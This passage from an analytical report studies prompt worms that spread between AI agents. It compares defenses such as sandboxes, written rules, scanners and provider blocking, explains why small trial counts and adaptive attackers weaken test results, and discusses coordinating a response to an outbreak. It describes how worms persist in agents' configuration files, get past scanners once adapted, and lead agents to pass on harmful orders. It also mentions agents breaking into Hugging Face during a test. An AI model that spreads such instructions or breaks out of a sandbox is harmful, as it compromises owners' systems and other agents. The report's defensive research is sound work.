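| Cowpox, Wu and colleagues | Random pairs sharing images | 128 | Infectious image took effect | In round 50: 94–99% → 0–3% | Less varied conversation | Once |
| FLP, Ma and colleagues | Random pairs sharing images | 128 | Infectious image took effect | Ever infected: over 95% → under 5.5% | Deleted about 19% of harmless images in one test | No |

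Readers can't rank these defenses by the percentages alone, because the tests measure different outcomes. On the AgentWorm testbed, 37% is the share of trials in which the worm persisted, ran and spread. In the chemistry laboratory, 10% is the share of runs that ended in an explosion, and it doesn't reflect how many agents passed on the order.

Researchers have tested other defenses only against attacks that don't copy themselves:

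- **Ordinary prompt injection:** CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA, SafeFlow, StruQ, the instruction hierarchy and Prompt Fencing.
- **Persuasion, malicious tools or false records:** G-Safeguard, INFA-Guard and BlindGuard.
- **Harmful or faulty entries in one agent's files:** file-protection instructions, operating system locks and memory repair.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures against a prompt worm: message caps, owner approval, circuit breakers, protecting hubs first, lineage tracking, restoring snapshots after an outbreak, signed messages, or self-spreading text cures.

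### When another team repeats the test

Most of these figures come from the people who designed the defense or built the worm. Independent retests are rare, and they show how much a result can depend on the setup.

G-Safeguard's designers reported that tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts succeeded 26% of the time without the defense and 3% with it. Zhou and colleagues retested it for comparison with INFA-Guard, using the same model and kind of layout, and got 67.5% without it and 13.1% with it. The proportional reduction was similar, at 88% and 81%, but the success rate with G-Safeguard was more than four times as high in the second test. For memory attacks, the proportional reduction also differed, at 27% in the first test and 53% in the second.

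To end an outbreak, an operator needs to know how often the worm still succeeds with a defense in place, because the reproduction number depends on that rate. A defense that removes four-fifths of infections may be enough against a worm that starts with a 26% success rate but too little against one that starts at 67.5%.

The retest of Cowpox by Ma and colleagues matched the original results more closely. In both tests, most agents still caught the infection at some point. But Zhou's and Ma's teams were each comparing a rival defense with their own, so neither had much reason to tune the rival carefully.

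### What a good test measures

Spread over several hops matters more than the first infection, but the AgentWorm defense trials counted an attack as successful if the worm appeared in the target's reply, whether or not another agent caught it. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of up to five hops, but without a defense, so nobody knows whether written rules would shorten those chains.

The chain that Papadopoulos and colleagues built is better suited to estimating p, the chance that an infected agent infects another agent it meets. At each hop, they run a fixed number of meetings and divide them equally among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that end in a new infection estimates p. An outbreak tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which means more than two if p is 50% and more than 20 if p is 5%.

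The fixed number keeps the experiment manageable, since following every infection would soon require thousands of meetings. But results at later hops are less certain than the published error bars suggest. All the infections at hop five may descend from one or two agents at hop one, and the error bars leave out uncertainty from earlier hops.

A test should also count **silent carriers** by recording separately whether the worm persisted, ran its payload and spread. Peigné and colleagues based their main result on explosions, but they also rated agents' responses on a five-point scale that distinguishes an agent that only follows the malicious order from one that also tries to make others comply. An agent that refuses the order but still forwards it would need its own category.

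**Reinfection after cleaning** has received little attention. Among the tests in the table, only the image simulations let recovered agents keep meeting infected ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a worm has infected much of a network, operators may have to reset most of the infected agents at once to stop it from coming back. A useful experiment would clean half the infected agents, return them to their usual contacts and shared files, and record how many are reinfected and how soon.

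Measuring false alarms requires a realistic sample of harmless messages. Tests of a detector should include quotations and forwarded announcements, which raised Xiao's false alarm rate to 44%. Tests of a warning should include genuine requests to change something and tell the rest of the team.

Useful work is best measured in the same runs as the attack, but Peigné and colleagues measured it separately. They took 30 agents that had each exchanged seven messages, added a defense, and gave them odd but harmless requests. This assumes that an agent given a defense midway behaves like one that had it from the start. They acknowledge that willingness to follow odd requests is only a stand-in for good teamwork, and suggest measuring what the whole system achieves. Their laboratory agents were already trying to improve the crystals they made, so a future test could measure both research progress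 and explosions in the same run.

### Simulated networks for testing worms

No existing test system covers all five measures. The AgentWorm testbed has the most realistic software, because it runs unmodified OpenClaw agents with real configuration files and restarts. Zhang and colleagues reset everything before each trial, which keeps the trials independent but means no agent has weeks of memories or half-finished work.

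The image simulations are better at showing how an outbreak rises and falls across a population. But their agents meet in random pairs, so the results can't show what happens around an orchestrator or within a group that talks every day. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives its 30 assistants more realistic contacts, through the files their users share, but doesn't test defenses.

Papadopoulos and colleagues used several environments, and their results depended heavily on which one. Agents in the chain wake up with little to do and a partner already connected, which encourages them to talk. On Clawstagram, their private copy of Moltbook, worms that relied on persuasion failed to spread. The researchers attribute this partly to agents trusting posts less and partly to unrelated posts diluting the worm's message. A defense tested only on Clawstagram would have looked excellent because it would have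 had almost nothing to stop.

Neither environment shows how a worm would fare among agents with long histories. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that long contexts could help or hinder it. They also optimized their worms for only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so a low infection rate on another model may be partly because the worm wasn't designed for it.

A more informative test would run several dozen OpenClaw agents on real tasks for a simulated month, connect them as a company would, and clean some of them during the run. It would be expensive, but it could build on existing code. Papadopoulos and colleagues have published their code and transcripts. Zhang and colleagues have released a minimal version of their code but withheld key parts of the attack.

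### What zero infections in 180 trials can show

Suppose a defense lets through a share p of attacks. The chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By a common convention, a clean record rules out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value still possible comes from setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when p is small the solution is

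p ≈ 3/n

With no infections in 180 trials, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. That would be enough for the worm to keep spreading in the AgentWorm projection with five contacts and 5% cleaning, though it would be negligible for most purposes. In that projection, the worm dies out only if it succeeds less than 1.05% of the time, and at 1.7% the reproduction number would be about 1.6.

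A defense exactly at the 1.05% threshold would get through 180 trials without an infection about 15% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 286 trials if there are no infections, or about 450 if there is one.

There were no infections in 180 trials of the sandbox. If a warning had the same result, an operator who is slow to clean infected agents still couldn't conclude that it would end an outbreak, because a warning works by influencing the model's decision, and the model may decide differently the next time. More trials would reveal rarer failures.

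Zhang and colleagues ran only five trials of the sandbox for each combination of model, route and payload, which they considered enough to confirm that the mechanism worked. More trials would add little, because the software discards the model's edits whatever they are, so the sandbox doesn't depend on the model's decision.

A sandbox can still fail for other reasons, such as a flaw in the container or a setting that doesn't do what its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite two user reports about OpenClaw's separate controls on commands. In one, a security setting had no effect in a particular release. In the other, permanently approving one harmless command approved far more than that command. Repeating the worm trials on a correctly configured machine wouldn't reveal faults like these. After every update, an operator should instead check that a test change made inside the sandbox doesn't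 reach the real file.

### Smaller samples and close results

The 180 trials are also spread across 36 combinations of four models, three routes and three payloads, with only five trials each. An attacker can pick the most effective combination, and five failed attacks in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. For a defense that relies on the model's judgement, ruling out a success rate of 1.05% for every combination would take more than 10,000 trials in total.

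The chemistry laboratory results have a similar problem. In five combinations of model and defense, no run ended in an explosion, and Peigné and colleagues report this as 100% with a margin of error of zero. With 36 runs, the true explosion rate could still be about 8%. It could be higher, because the researchers ran 12 attack prompts three times each, and repeating a prompt provides less evidence than testing a new one. Zhang and colleagues treat a zero more carefully in their survey of OpenClaw configurations. None of the 36 backup files limited shell commands, and the interval they give for the true share of files that do extends to 9.7%.

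Small samples also affect comparisons between defenses. When Zhang and colleagues moved from the weakest written rules to the middle level, the success rate for worms in skills rose from 65% to 75%. They suggest this happened because the worm was already in the agent's trusted configuration file. But each figure comes from only 60 trials, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

The overall rates for those two levels, 55% and 53%, each have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With two contacts and half the infected agents cleaned per cycle, the threshold is 50%, so the trials can't show whether either set of rules would end the outbreak.

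Errors in judging infections matter more when the infection rate is lower. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a language model to decide whether an agent's files show an infection, after finding that judging transcripts or questioning the agents gave noisier results. If such a judge wrongly marked 1% of healthy agents as infected, it would be nearly useless for measuring a true rate of 1%. The keyword search that Zhang and colleagues use is more objective, but it could miss a worm that the agent had reworded.

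### Attackers who adapt

These margins of error assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defenses were near zero.

Tests of the Hermes Agent scanner show the same problem with a worm. The scanner blocked the original AgentWorm payloads in every attempt, but it flagged none of the three versions that Zhang and colleagues then adapted. Testing only the original worm would have made the scanner's protection look perfect.

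Their tests of written rules were less demanding. The infected agent could adapt to each conversation by rephrasing its request and trying again, but the researchers used fixed templates and didn't redesign them to beat the rules. They acknowledge that other wording might produce different results. Peigné and colleagues describe their own attacks as simple and recommend testing against stronger ones, although their agents' rewording added variety to the 12 original prompts.

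Papadopoulos and colleagues went further by letting worms evolve against their warning, but their search could have missed weak worms. Their usual procedure gives each candidate three parallel tries at infecting a first agent. If they did the same here, a worm that infects one agent in 20 would fail all three about 86% of the time. Their scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so the search might still have kept such a worm and improved it.

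A worm that infected 5% of agents at every hop would be well above the 1.05% threshold. The one candidate known to reach that rate never got past the first hop, so it posed no threat to a network. But a search designed to find worms that spread reliably could discard others that spread just well enough to persist in networks where infected agents are cleaned slowly.

The size of the search for attacks also affects how far a test can be relied on. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried just over 150 candidates on one model, while *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 4,002 development jobs to find an attack that spread reliably on GPT-5.6 Luna. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a determined attacker might search much longer than the warning's testers did. Evaluations should report how many candidates they tried, how many times they tested each one and what feedback the attacker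 received.

Testers can avoid part of this problem for limits outside the model by assuming, as *Bounded Agents* does, that the attacker has already fooled the model. The result then doesn't depend on how persuasive the testers' attacks are. A warning can't be tested this way, because a fooled model has by definition ignored it.

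## Who would install the defenses and coordinate in an outbreak

The sandbox stopped AgentWorm in every trial, but it helps only the owners who turn it on. Zhang and colleagues think adoption is now the main obstacle, since OpenClaw already includes a control that breaks the infection cycle and hardly anyone seems to use it. Others doubt that the technology is ready. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security advisor, said that "there's no perfectly secure set-up, even to this date", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. If Zhang and colleagues are right, better defaults and agreements between companies would do more good than a new defense.

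### What OpenClaw owners had switched on

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub, 104 files from 88 projects. Of these, 36 were backups of configurations that people had run and 14 belonged to active deployments. None of those 50 limited shell commands or turned on the sandbox.

The survey covers only people who publish their settings, which a company with careful security probably wouldn't do. The sample is also small. The survey found no sandbox in 14 active deployments, but by the method Zhang and colleagues used for the backups, the true rate of sandbox use could be as high as 23%.

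The survey may also have missed some sandboxes. It searched for a setting called `tools.sandbox`, but in OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.6.9, owners turn the sandbox on through `agents.defaults.sandbox` or a setting for each agent. OpenClaw may have changed the name after the survey, but if it hadn't, the search could have counted some protected agents as unprotected.

Many owners start from a template that someone else wrote. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 templates for `SOUL.md`, the file that defines an agent's personality and limits, and found some security advice in 45% of them, such as never recording passwords in logs. They report in one place that no template told the agent to protect its own configuration from other agents' instructions, and in another that "fewer than 5" did. The difference hardly matters, because AgentWorm still succeeded 37% of the time against even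 the strictest written rules.

### OpenClaw's defaults since the survey

OpenClaw's maintainers have tightened some defaults. In January 2026, *clawdbot 2026.1.8* stopped strangers from sending direct messages to an agent unless its owner allowed it. A test release at the end of March refused to install add-ons when OpenClaw's scanner found dangerous code. Zhang and colleagues ran AgentWorm on a version from earlier that month, so their results for skills don't reflect this change. The change might not have helped much, since a similar scanner in Hermes Agent missed every version of the worm that they had adapted to it.

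The sandbox seems to have stayed off by default. The documentation for version 2026.6.9 calls it optional. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an August article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off. In late October, ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarized one user's test of version 2026.9.3, in which the agent could change and delete files outside its workspace and OpenClaw's built-in security audit listed the disabled sandbox as a critical problem.

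Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to ship with its sandbox on by default. NanoClaw, a rival launched in February 2026, shows that this is possible, since it runs agents in containers as part of its basic design. People had downloaded it 100,000 times when TechTarget published *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*. In that article, the analyst Torsten Volk says OpenClaw's security is weak because it began as one developer's proof of concept, which the developer never meant people to rely on.

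Changing the default wouldn't be enough, because owners can turn a sandbox off if it gets in their way. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, told TechTarget that agents "break the container model". Containers are designed for software that nobody changes while it runs, but an agent immediately tries to install programs and edit files. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* adds that every sandbox removes some of the access that makes an agent useful.

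Sandboxes also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes one in OpenShell, a sandbox system that OpenClaw can use. The flaw let an attacker write to files outside the sandbox, which a sandbox must prevent to stop a worm from persisting. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.4.22, but only owners who install the update get the fix.

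Owners of agents that can start afresh each session only have to turn on the sandbox, but agents that need to remember things between sessions still lack a well-tested defense.

### What each company could do

Once a worm is spreading, several companies could each stop part of it.

**Model providers** may be the first to see an infection. AgentWorm lives in a file that the agent's software sends to the model at the start of every session, so the provider receives the worm's text even when the owner notices nothing. The provider could refuse to process that text or block the account. Providers can block accounts on a large scale. Google banned thousands of users whose OpenClaw agents had overloaded one of its services, according to a promotional article, TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*. But a provider can't edit the infected file, and the owner can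 switch the agent to another provider by changing a few settings.

**Framework maintainers** can write an update that removes the worm or closes the route it used. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* reports that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a serious flaw within 24 hours of learning about it, but users then had to upgrade. Maintainers may not know how many agents need the update. OpenClaw's own project counted about 40,000 active copies, while the United Nations University's *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it* reports that 135,000 were exposed to the internet in early 2026.

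**Marketplaces** can remove a malicious skill, which prevents any later infection that depends on downloading it, but they would need to find it first. UNU puts the share of malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace at 12%, while TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* cites an estimate of about 20% from the security company Bitdefender. Removing a skill does not remove the worm from agents that have already copied it into their configuration.

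**Messaging platforms** have records of which accounts wrote to which others, so they can trace contacts and suspend infected accounts. They can also filter known worm text, unless only the sender and recipient can decrypt the messages.

Only the operators and owners who run the agents can clean them, but they have the least reason to look for a worm that does them no visible harm.

### An outbreak across two frameworks

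Suppose a worm starts in a skill for framework A and reaches agents on framework B through shared chat channels. This is plausible, because Zha and Wang's worms crossed between frameworks without any changes for each one. The agents use models from three providers:

| Time | Event | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Agents on framework A install the skill and start repeating the worm in chat channels | Nobody has noticed |
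| Monday, 3 p.m. | Provider 1 finds the same odd startup instruction in hundreds of customers' prompts and blocks it | It can't tell where the instruction came from |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | Provider 2 finds a reworded version and begins its own investigation | It doesn't know what provider 1 has found |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | An owner reports the skill, and the marketplace removes it | The marketplace can't clean agents that installed it |
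| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Framework A's maintainers release an update that deletes the worm | They can't make owners install it |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Agents on framework B reinfect agents on framework A | Nobody has told framework B's maintainers |

Provider 3 never learns about the worm. Most of these gaps are in information, and one message from provider 1 on Monday afternoon could have closed several of them. But provider 1 might hesitate to send it, because a company can legitimately give hundreds of its agents the same startup instruction.

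Another gap is that no company has the authority to pause every chat channel the worm uses or order owners to update. Framework B's maintainers would also have to write their own cleanup program, because frameworks keep their standing instructions in different places. Zha and Wang found 31 files and other stores that could carry a worm across the three frameworks they studied.

It makes a large difference how many providers act. Suppose 40% of the agents use provider 1, 30% use provider 2, 20% use provider 3 and 10% run a model on their owner's computer. A provider that recognizes the worm perfectly makes all its customers' agents immune. With five contacts per cycle and AgentWorm's average success rate of 63%, the threshold from the AgentWorm projection gives the share of infected agents that operators would still have to clean:

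| Providers that block the worm | Agents that can still catch it | Cleaning needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Provider 1 | 60% | 65% |
| Providers 1 and 2 | 30% | 49% |
| All three | 10% | 24% |

One provider acting alone helps very little, even if it is the largest. Providers would also miss some attempts. If all three caught only 58%, the share of Xiao's rewritten instructions that the Morris II guardrail caught, operators would have to clean about 60% of infected agents per cycle.

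### The Morris worm and Conficker

Computer security had the same problem in November 1988, when the Morris worm (the namesake of Morris II) spread across the early Internet. Researchers at several universities worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to tell everyone else. Some sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so missed the emails explaining the fix. Within weeks, the US defense research agency DARPA funded a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as CERT/CC.

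CERT/CC gave people one place to report an attack and get reliable advice. It couldn't make anyone follow that advice, but in the hypothetical outbreak, even a center with the same limit could have told provider 2 and framework B's maintainers about the worm on Monday. The center would need a way to reach people that doesn't depend on the affected agents, since an owner who has disconnected an email agent won't get a warning sent to it.

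The Conficker worm, which appeared in late 2008, required organizations to act together as well as issue advice. It infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month before the worm appeared, because many owners had not installed the patch. Each infected computer generated a daily list of web addresses and checked them for new instructions. In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organizations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to register or block those addresses before the worm's author could use them. A later version of the worm generated 50,000 addresses a day, so the group needed help from address registries in many countries.

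In its own review, the group said its greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected computers, and its greatest failure was not cleaning them. The same approach could work against an AgentWorm payload that fetches orders from an attacker's address. It would also stop a worm that relies on one web page or skill. But it wouldn't stop agents from passing on a worm by direct message, and the infected files would still need cleaning.

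### The attack on Hugging Face

In a more recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI ran all the agents involved. This was not a prompt worm, but it is a useful comparison.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to respond because it ran both the model and the agents and could stop them all itself. In an OpenClaw outbreak, the agents would belong to thousands of owners, and several companies would have to agree on what was happening before they could stop most of the agents.

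### Sharing a worm's description

Companies already have ways to tell each other about software flaws. The four flaws in The Hacker News' report are listed in CVE, a public catalog that numbers flaws so that everyone can refer to the same one. The researchers told OpenClaw about them before publishing. Zhang and colleagues did the same with AgentWorm, and Zha and Wang notified the maintainers of all three frameworks they attacked.

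That process suits a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, because the maintainers can prepare a fix in private. During an outbreak, secrecy would keep the maintainers of other frameworks from protecting their own systems. There may also be no flaw to catalog if the worm only uses permissions that the agents are supposed to have.

Broader arrangements for sharing information also exist. In 2024 MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, launched a scheme for sharing anonymized reports of AI incidents. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats. An agreement between model developers could have connected the three providers in the hypothetical outbreak, but the marketplace and the two frameworks would also have needed to join. The vaccine format that Shen and colleagues proposed could carry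 warnings between all of them, but it is still only a design.

Participants would also have to decide what to send. A fingerprint of the worm's exact text is safe to share but stops matching as soon as an agent changes a word. The address of a malicious page or the name of a skill is more useful, because agents pass it on unchanged. For a worm that agents rewrite, a description of its instructions may be the best option, though a model would then have to judge each match. Sending the full text is risky, because a security team's agents might read the report and become infected.

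### Private messages, shutdown power and local models

The strongest privacy objection is to messaging platforms scanning for worms. OpenClaw works with Signal and WhatsApp, which encrypt messages so that the company running the service can't read them. Weakening that encryption would expose everyone's conversations, including those of people who have no agent. It is also unnecessary, since an agent's own software can check each message after decryption. The platform could still limit how many accounts an agent contacts.

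Model providers receive their customers' text, but some customers have agreements that restrict how long a provider can keep it or who can look at it. A provider could intrude less on customers' privacy by searching only for a specific, confirmed worm, and by sharing the worm's description and the number of infected accounts but not the customers' prompts.

Giving providers this role also gives a few companies the power to shut down a large share of the world's agents, which they could do by mistake or to hurt a competitor's product. *OpenClaw security issues continue as SecureClaw open source tool debuts* reports that OpenClaw's creator joined OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenAI would support the foundation taking over the project. Other providers might reasonably wonder whose interests an emergency request to block agents would serve. Narrow powers would ease this concern. Blocking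 one text for 48 hours, telling the affected owners why and publishing the decision afterward would do much less damage than closing accounts.

No provider can block an agent that runs on a local model. OpenClaw can work entirely offline with one, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and an owner whose account a provider has blocked could switch to a local model and keep the infected files. Local agents would be a serious problem if they made up most of the network. In the example they make up 10%, and with the other 90% immune, an infected local agent gets on average one chance every two cycles to reach another agent that can catch the worm. It also has to go through a chat service, mail server or shared folder, and whoever runs that service can still cut it off.
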